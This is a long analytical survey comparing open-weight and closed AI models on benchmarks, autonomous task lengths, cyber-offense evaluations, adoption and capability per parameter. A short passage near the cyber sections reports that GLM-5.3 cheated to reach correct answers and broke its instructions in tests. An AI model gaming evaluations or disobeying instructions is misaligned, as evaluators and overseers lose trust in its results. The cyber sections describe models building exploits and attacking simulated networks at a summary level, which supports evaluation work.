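This kind of tuning teaches real skills, and closed developers do it too. Lambert rejects the idea that overfitting explains the leading Chinese developers' results. He presumes only that they focus "slightly more on benchmarks", because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. Large differences on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 fit that view, since those tasks are unlike the ones most developers practise on.

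Developers also choose which test results to publish. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) reviewed the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Of the 35, 24 were vision or agentic tests, none covered handling very long texts, and none was a demanding test of pure mathematics. When Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

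Contamination, a more serious charge than tuning, means that a test's questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Outsiders can rarely inspect that data, but they can make a rough check by comparing a model's scores on old and new editions of an exam. Artificial Analysis tested models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The open-weight Chinese models scored 21% lower on average on the newer edition, while closed Western models scored 10% lower. The score of DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 fell from 89.3% to 76.0%, while o3's fell from 90.3% to 88.3%.

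That difference could come from contamination or weaker generalization, meaning a model's skills carry over less well to new questions. The result is also fragile, since Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost only two points, and two other groups that ran both exams found a much smaller difference or almost none. A few of the 2025 questions also had near-copies online before the exam. Tuning and selective reporting are better-supported explanations for the gap than contamination.

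Faulty hosting can make open-weight models look worse than they are. People who run private tests must keep the questions away from the developers, so they often send them to an outside host that promises not to retain data. Epoch AI does this for FrontierMath, as do the people who run WeirdML. A software error or subtle difference in the host's setup may lower a model's scores without causing an obvious failure. This would affect private tests most and could explain part of the difference that the 17-benchmark study found.

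It probably does not explain CAISI's results. CAISI downloaded the weights of both models and ran them on its own rented servers with the developers' recommended settings. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond and two of Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2.

### The case against CAISI's method

CAISI's figure of eight months depends on its choice of tests. CAISI weights its five domains equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine it reported, so it counted for more than any one of the three mathematics tests, on which V4 Pro did well. CAISI also wrote PortBench, and outsiders cannot check that test's questions for mistakes or bias. A sceptic could add that CAISI is part of a government with an interest in showing that American models are ahead.

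Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. CAISI ran every model in the same general-purpose scaffold with a fixed token budget, which may suit some models better than others. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026), an industry analyst firm's survey of mostly self-reported scores, puts V4 Pro at about 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, seven points above CAISI's result. Prompts can have effects of similar size. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

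CAISI responds to the first objection that it fixed its test suite in advance rather than choosing tests by their results. In response to the second, it acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' and attributes this to its prompts, scaffold and budget. It also used Z.ai's prompt for GLM-5.2's reported scores, which favoured the Chinese model. Its ARC-AGI-2 scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are about six points below the official ones, so its scoring lowers American models' scores as well.

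These answers leave some room for doubt. A suite fixed in advance may still be unrepresentative, and reproducing a question-and-answer score does not show that a scaffold suits a model in long coding tasks. But V4 Pro lags by 8.5 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses different tests and a different formula, so eight months is a better estimate of its lag in general ability than two. The shorter lag may be more useful to someone whose work resembles the public tests.

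### Grading on real work

Both kinds of benchmark differ somewhat from real jobs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports results from GDPval-AA v2, which compares models on professional tasks. Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, the largest Elo difference among the benchmarks Mozilla compared. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons with K3. On the Intelligence Index, K3 was only two points behind Fable 5.

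Open-weight models do better at some kinds of work than others. K3 came first on Frontend Code Arena, where developers vote between pieces of website code without knowing which model wrote them. DeepSeek V4 Pro was clearly weak at working with very long documents. It scored 41% on a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, compared with 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Accounts from heavy users fit these results. Lambert finds the open models less robust on long inputs, and has to clear an agent's working memory and restart more often with them than with Claude or OpenAI's Codex. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, although their own composite of coding and research tests may rank K3 above it. They attribute the mismatch partly to Anthropic's better surrounding products, such as Claude Code, and largely to benchmarks being an imperfect guide to real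 work. One company's preference is weak evidence about the models themselves, especially when the software around a model affects that preference.

### Price and adoption

Open-weight models can win customers without matching the frontier. Mozilla puts K3's list price at 30% of Fable 5's. But price per token is a poor guide to the total cost of a task, because one model may use several times as many tokens as another to complete it. For instance, scaling01 judges K3's reasoning less efficient than the American models'.

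CAISI compared the cost of V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini on tasks that both solved. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that it found comparable in both performance and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. V4 Pro's output tokens cost less, as did its cached input tokens, which the server had stored from an earlier request, but its uncached input tokens cost more than twice as much. CAISI had found DeepSeek's earlier models worse than American ones on cost.

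The comparison with GPT-5.4 mini leaves out failed attempts, which customers also pay for, and excludes both held-out benchmarks for technical reasons. It may also be out of date, because DeepSeek raised its output prices in August 2026 to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level, according to Mozilla.

By then open-weight models had a large share of the traffic that outsiders can count. On OpenRouter, a service that lets software send requests to many different models, DeepSeek overtook Google on 3 August to rank first by weekly requests. Google had held first place for 51 weeks. Eight of the top ten models on OpenRouter by tokens processed that month were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's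 API at the end of March.

Both figures are limited because OpenRouter's data excludes requests that customers send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the Fireworks comparison uses one company's figure for August and another's for March. Token counts also give more weight to models that write long responses.

Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed about 1,400 developers and found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were used in finished products 12 percentage points less often. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure, at 27%, while 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Mozilla concludes that the tools around open models hold them back more than capability does. The answers are consistent with that, but developers tend to give a model tasks they expect it to be able to do, so many would never run into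 its limits.

The most detailed record of company use comes from a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 20 November. The committees' Republican chairmen wrote that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, customizable and competitive with leading American systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. It also found that the best American open-weight model placed tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese models.

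The committees examined three companies. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot.

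These cases show that the models are good enough for particular jobs at a particular price, but not that they match the frontier, since a company has no reason to pay for the strongest model to summarize a support call. Cost may also outweigh other concerns. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the view of Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, that companies will ignore security and safety problems to get a lower initial cost. Composer 2's success also reflects Anysphere's further training as well as Moonshot's work on the base model.

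A model with higher test scores can have fewer downloads. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. It scored 56.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, against 42.6% for OpenAI's gpt-oss. But in its first month, it had less than 5% as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as gpt-oss did in its first month. One reason may be that Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters, too many for most people's hardware, while the smaller gpt-oss model runs on a home computer.

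Adoption figures can understate use as well as overstate it. Airbnb and DoorDash paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they ran, so this use would not appear in those developers' sales. The public learned that Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified the model.

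## Tests of long autonomous tasks

A model can summarize a support call in one step, but repairing a large program or attacking a company's network takes dozens or hundreds, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. Two models that perform almost equally well on short tasks can therefore perform very differently on long ones.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, meaning success at one doesn't change the odds at the next, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 50-step task 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time, while one that gets 97% right completes it 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22% of the time. A difference of two percentage points per step therefore becomes a difference of 39 points on the task.

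The formula also gives the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln p. This is 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and 23 steps at 97%, so a model that makes a third as many errors can handle tasks three times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that once accuracy is high, a small gain in it produces a large gain in task length. For example, going from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length to 138 steps, though a test of single steps would barely show the improvement.

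Real agents break these assumptions. They can notice and fix mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the formula predicts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that their accuracy also changes during a task. Steps differ in difficulty too, so a single hard one may stop a model that could do all the others. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful baseline that nobody has confirmed as a law. It suggests that runs tend to either go well or go catastrophically wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

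### Time horizons of open-weight models

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. Each model attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve of its success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, which is usually several times less than the human time.

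METR has measured few open-weight models. In 2025 it tested six from DeepSeek and Qwen, and judged that the mid-2025 DeepSeek models had about the same autonomous abilities as frontier models from late 2024, a lag of roughly half a year or a little more. METR added gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking that November, but no other open-weight model up to its May 2026 update, according to the log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others had been far from the frontier at release.

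Mozilla nevertheless fitted trends to METR's data in September 2026 and estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It found that the horizon of closed models, the task length at which they succeed half the time, doubles every 5.5 months. A 4.4-month lag therefore makes their horizon 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as that of open-weight models. If Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, the open-weight equivalent is about seven hours. Mozilla's conclusion that either kind of model can do tasks under eight hours and neither can do tasks over twelve is too simple, because models fail at some tasks shorter than their horizon and complete some longer ones.

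Mozilla has an interest in the answer, since it has long campaigned for an open web and its report opens by arguing for owning AI models instead of renting them. The report also describes its calculation as simplified. The larger problem is the forecast that the open-weight horizon will double every 3.9 months, fast enough to overtake the closed models in about 11 months if both trends continued. A handful of open-weight measurements is too few to support it. The estimate of 4.4 months is plausible mainly because it is close to lags that other groups found on other tests.

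Time horizons also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and removing them made little difference to most models' 50% horizons. But METR (2026) found that it lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, which would take it from 12 hours to about seven, a change as large as the gap in Mozilla's fit. METR also suspects that errors in the human times inflate the horizons of the strongest models. One correction would lower them by about 30%, though METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

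By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's existing tasks, and METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. It published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include much longer ones and some that need judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new evaluations for METR, whose staff found none of the designs useful. Because even the leading models failed this task, it can't show how far behind the open-weight models are.

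Newer tests offer some evidence that the gap widens on longer software projects. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified. On two tests of longer projects, gentic.news reported that GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's leading models by 48.9 to 69.7 on NL2Repo and 13.0 to 26.0 on SWE-Marathon. The comparison is rough because the closed models differ, but the wider gaps are consistent with errors compounding over longer tasks.

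### Short and long cyber tests in the UK

The clearest comparison of short and long tasks comes from cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on both kinds of task in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

The short tests were 70 "narrow" tasks, each testing a particular security skill. The institute graded 18 as suitable for a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models released four months before it. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

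The long test used a "cyber range", a simulated network with deliberate weaknesses. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cybersecurity, so V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier. The institute's other ranges gave broadly similar results.

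CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6, although it estimated that the model lagged by six months overall. The table includes that result and a later estimate from Epoch AI.

| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
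| UK AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |

The institute's headline estimate was a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The evidence that the gap has shrunk comes mostly from the narrow tasks. A lag of nearly seven months on the range would also fit the earlier estimate, and V4 Pro's result on the range falls outside the new one. The institute treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

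The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. These are estimates from price lists, since the institute ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers.

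At those prices, one run with Opus costs as much as about 71 with V4 Pro. Even if DeepSeek's price rise in August had multiplied the whole cost of a V4 Pro run by 4.6, one Opus run would cost as much as about 15. A forum user, louismegatron, has argued from METR's data that Chinese open-weight models can match the leading Western ones by trying twice, and still cost less. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a model that succeeds half the time should reach 75% with two attempts.

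METR's results suggest a smaller benefit from a second attempt. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an open-weight model followed the same pattern and solved the tasks with mixed results half the time. A second attempt would raise its overall success rate from 50% to only 58%, and the user would need a way to tell which attempt had worked.

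### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as the UK study came out, and the British and American institutes tested it together (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They published a preliminary assessment on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had done so before, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten.

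The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks. Each task gives the model a known flaw in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and the test scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, which would let an attacker take over the target, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

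K3 was thus a clear advance on GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, but still far from the frontier. The assessment does not convert the results into months. Its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than those for other models because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The institutes turned off the closed models' external safeguards for the tests, so the results compare K3 with the most those models can do rather than with what ordinary customers can get from them.

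Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 three weeks after the first version of that assessment. By the company's own results, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both on ExploitBench. Anthropic then compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected partners because of its cyber abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that such abilities had now reached an open-weight model. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview did so in 56; on another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%.

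The gap between 50 and 56 is small enough that it could be chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants customers and governments to worry about open-weight models without safeguards, so its tests need outside support. Fasano and colleagues note some from CAISI, which had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview but still trailed the frontier. In the joint British and American test in July, the best models achieved the most severe outcome about half the time, compared with 12% of attempts for GLM-5.3 in Anthropic's test. Any differences between the two set-ups probably don't explain all of that gap.

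*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) also estimates a lag for GLM-5.3, using the Cyber ECI, a version of Epoch AI's index for cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the index, with a score that the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. All these cyber results predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, so they can't show whether the lag of about three months that Raschka found in December for that model on general tests also holds in cybersecurity.

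### Missing skill or a lost thread

A model may stall in a long cyberattack because it can't do the next step. It may also stall on a step it could do because it has forgotten what it found earlier, drifted away from the goal, or wrongly decided that it had finished. UK AISI says its data can't separate a lack of cyber skill from an inability to keep planning and working.

GLM-5.2's progress suggests that it hit an obstacle at a particular point. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stopped making progress. An agent that made random errors at a steady rate would fall behind gradually. K3's results also suggest that the steps vary in difficulty. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed one run in ten would get past each step about 93% of the time and would reach step 12 on average,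 but K3 reached step 17. Ten runs are too few to rule out equally hard steps, but both models' results fit better with a few hard steps late in the attack.

The exploit-building results support the explanation that the models lack skill. K3 failed all 41 ExploitBench tasks, and difficulty navigating a large network can't explain much of that, because the benchmark gives the model the flaw at the start. GLM-5.3's progress also suggests that developers can train this skill fairly quickly. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), but Vonk reports that GLM-5.2 scored zero on the 100 tasks where GLM-5.3 scored 4%.

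Some evidence also suggests that length itself is a problem. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks and nearly seven on the range, and V4 Pro's lag grew too. Clark reads this as a sign that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but generalize less well than closed models. That may be right, but weaker generalization is hard to distinguish from poor memory for a long task. V4 Pro was notably weak at finding facts in very long texts, which would hurt its performance in a run of 100 million tokens even if it had every skill the attack needs.

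A better test would keep the skills the same and change only the length. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) takes this approach, using families of tasks that need increasing numbers of steps. It found that performance fell sharply as tasks grew longer and that the length at which this happened differed between fields, so a result from cybersecurity may not apply to office work or programming. The same method could be used to compare open-weight and closed models that perform equally well on the shortest tasks, to show how much of the remaining gap comes from length.

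### Token limits and scaffolds

A run also ends when the model runs out of tokens, so a failure caused by the limit can look like a lack of ability. UK AISI checked this on its narrow tasks by rerunning the full set of 96 with a limit of 50 million tokens, 20 times the original. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models. On the range, GLM-5.2's progress levelled off before it reached the limit, which suggests that a somewhat higher limit would not have taken it much further.

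Models with equal token limits can differ greatly in cost. For the price of one Opus run on the range, V4 Pro could have used about seven billion tokens. thezvi points out that all of K3's published benchmark results came from its maximum effort setting, typically with many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol used in similar tests. K3 would therefore probably be further behind in a comparison at equal tokens than in its published scores, though a comparison at equal cost might favour it.

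The scaffold, the software around the model, affects long tasks more than short ones because it controls what the model can still see after hours of work. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes agents that lose track of what they have done and what the task still requires, and that judge for themselves when they have finished. It proposes a scaffold that divides the work into stages and has each one checked independently before the next begins. If a scaffold like this helps an open-weight model continue where it had stalled, the model already had the skill. Scaffolds can also introduce errors. *The Horizon Gap* warns that a scaffold that shortens the record of a long run to save space may drop an early instruction that has not come up since.

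METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks, and checks that the token budget was large enough. UK AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Anyone who downloads the weights can keep improving the scaffold for as long as they like, so a lag measured soon after release may shrink without a new model.

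Evaluators also have to check that a model succeeded without cheating. METR looks for runs in which the model cheated and corrects their scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, break its instructions. Evaluators who miss this kind of behavior will credit a model with skill it did not use.

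### Networks without defenders

The Last Ones has no security staff watching the network and no defensive software. The model starts with access to the network, faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and has at least one path to the end, which the designers made sure exists. The two institutes concluded from K3's single completed run that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in.

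Defenders could make repeated attempts less useful. If K3 completes the range one time in ten, ten independent runs give it a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single run by the best closed models. In the simulation, failed runs only use up tokens, but on a real network any of them might alert the owner, who could then close the way in. The range may therefore understate the advantage of a more reliable model. Good defences might also stop every current model early on, in which case the gap would hardly matter.

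Tests on real software are somewhat less artificial. Vonk describes how an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 attack a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention, and got a working attack that used previously unknown flaws. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. Nobody was defending the browsers during these tests, however.

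## Trend studies of capability per parameter

The open-weight models closest to the frontier are too large for almost anyone to run at home. How soon a laptop or gaming computer can do the same work depends largely on how much capability developers can get out of a fixed number of parameters. Capability per parameter has grown quickly since 2023, but much faster for some kinds of task than others.

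### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this growth with a quantity they call capability density. It is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model, divided by the number the model actually has. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The calculation has four steps:

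1. Fit loss to size. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case worked answers to benchmark questions. The researchers trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted L = aN^−α + bD^−β, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
2. Fit benchmark score to loss. Most of the reference models were too weak to beat random guessing, so the researchers used larger, fully trained models to fit an S-shaped curve, S = c / (1 + e^−γ(L − l)) + d, where S is the score.
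3. Work backwards through both equations. The score of the model under study gives a loss, and that loss gives N̂, the size of a reference model that would reach it after training on one trillion tokens.
4. Divide by the actual size, so that the density is ρ = N̂ / N.

The first LLaMA, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By 2024, Google's Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, which came from some of the researchers' own company, had reached about 3. Across 29 models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The journal version of November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

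At that rate, density grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.5) ≈ 10.8 in a year. If a model needs 31 billion parameters to reach a given score today, a model with 2.9 billion, small enough to run on a phone, should reach it a year from now.

Two Alibaba models allow a rough check of the law against later data. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 from July 2025 scores 145.8 on ECI, and the hosted version of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, from February 2026, scores 144.9. The size fell 6.7-fold in seven months, while the law predicts a fourfold fall. But the law describes the densest model at each date, and the 235-billion-parameter model probably wasn't the densest of its time. Xiao and colleagues found that very large models often have low density because developers can't afford to train them as thoroughly. Comparing an old large model with a new small one therefore tends to exaggerate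 the trend.

### What the doubling time depends on

The doubling time depends on the choice of reference models. In step 3, N̂ is proportional to (L − bD^−β)^(−1/α), where α describes how much the reference models gain from size. If another training recipe halved α and left the rest unchanged, the same improvement in loss would count as twice as many doublings, and the doubling time would be 1.75 months instead of 3.5.

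The method also extrapolates far beyond the models that Xiao and colleagues trained for the loss fit. Gemma 2 9B's density of 3 makes it equal to a 27-billion-parameter reference model, over 30 times larger than any of those models. The trillion training tokens in step 3 are about 20 times the most used to train any of them. The loss of a reference model trained on a trillion tokens can't fall below bD^−β, however large N becomes, so a model with a lower loss has no finite density.

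All five benchmarks behind the law are public and include short programming exercises that strong models now solve easily. The researchers tested only base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned, partly because fine-tuning data can resemble test questions. But some developers mix such data into pre-training, as the researchers acknowledge, so tuning to the benchmarks may still inflate the trend. The law may also miss much of the progress since late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, because it leaves out post-training.

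For mixture-of-experts models, density also depends on which parameters are counted. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active. Dividing by the active count instead of the total makes its density almost 12 times as high, equal to a year of growth under the law. Neither count predicts performance well by itself. Epoch AI lists GPQA Diamond scores for three comparable Qwen3 reasoning models that Alibaba released in April 2025. The mixture-of-experts model, with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, scored 62%, compared with 60% for a dense 14-billion-parameter model and 67% for a dense 32-billion-parameter model. It needed about as much memory as the larger dense model and scored closer to the smaller one, but used far less arithmetic per token.

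### The lag on one gaming card

Epoch AI measured the same progress in calendar time. In its latest study of consumer hardware, from August 2025, it examined how long models that fit on one top gaming graphics card take to match frontier performance.

The study first worked out what fits. At 4 bits each, plus some overhead, parameters take up about 0.54 bytes. The model also needs 6.6 gibibytes of working memory, called the cache, to handle a text of 8,000 tokens, and other software needs about 2. (A gibibyte is about 1.07 gigabytes.) NVIDIA's RTX 5090 has 29.8 gibibytes, enough for about 40 billion parameters, and the older RTX 4090 has room for about 28 billion. Epoch AI then drew one trend line through the best models within these limits and another through the frontier, and measured the average distance between them:

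| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (votes between two anonymous answers) | 12.4 months |

LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, one point less than OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier. The lag is longest on LM Arena, the only measure that relies on people's preferences. That fits Epoch AI's warning that developers are more likely to optimize small models for particular benchmarks, which would make the lag longer in real use than on benchmarks. But small models were also improving faster than frontier models on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80.

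The limit of 40 billion parameters is generous for reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that these models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would need about 15 gibibytes of cache. By the same arithmetic, the RTX 5090 would have room for only about 25 billion parameters unless the user compressed the cache.

ECI scores give a rough estimate of the lag for 2026. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B came out just over ten months after o3, the first closed model in Epoch AI's frontier series with a higher score. The 90% interval for Qwen's score, 141.0 to 151.4, is consistent with a lag of about three to 14 months. The central estimate is within the earlier range of six to 12 months.

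### Small models of 2026 beside GPT-5

By April 2026, two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, had matched GPT-5 at its low and medium reasoning settings on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Those settings give GPT-5 less reasoning time than its high setting. Gemma 4 31B was released eight months after GPT-5, so it probably lagged GPT-5 by at least that long on this index.

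| Test | Small model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Index (multi-step work with tools) | Qwen3.5 27B: 55 | Medium: 46 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | Gemma 4 31B: 36% | Low: 27% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Gemma 4 31B: 23% | Low: 18% |
| AA-Omniscience (facts, with a penalty for wrong answers) | Qwen3.5 27B: −42; Gemma 4 31B: −45 | Medium and low: −10 |

The totals were equal, but the small models scored higher on multi-step work and hard reasoning and far lower on facts.

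Informal tests also show small models' progress on agentic work. In *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, Couch (2026) gave laptop-sized models a small coding job that involved using tools. Three older models failed every time, while Gemma 4 26B-A4B and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B each succeeded 90% of the time, about as often as the frontier models tested. Couch describes this as four months of progress, but gpt-oss-20b, the newest of the older models, came out almost seven months before Qwen 3.5. Pass-or-fail tests can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

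Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight models that run on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory, which allows much larger models. On one version of the Intelligence Index, Llama 3 70B scored 10 in May 2024, gpt-oss-120b scored 33 in October 2025 and Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 in May 2026. The article overstates the overall trend by calling it a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, since twice the score on a set of tests isn't twice the ability. The clearer finding is that Qwen3.6 27B outscored gpt-oss-120b, which has more than four times as many parameters.

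### Where the growth comes from

Developers now train small models on far more text than they once thought worthwhile. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that, for a fixed amount of training compute, the best model is trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. That rule does not account for the cost of running the model. A smaller model trained for longer costs more to train than a Chinchilla-optimal model with the same performance, but it is cheaper to run. Epoch AI found that the number of training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

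This practice, called overtraining, has diminishing returns. In the loss formula, more data shrinks bD^−β but doesn't change aN^−α, so eventually only more parameters or a better recipe will help. Overtraining also means that a small model can take a lot of compute to train. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, nearly as much as the largest Llama 2, which had 70 billion parameters.

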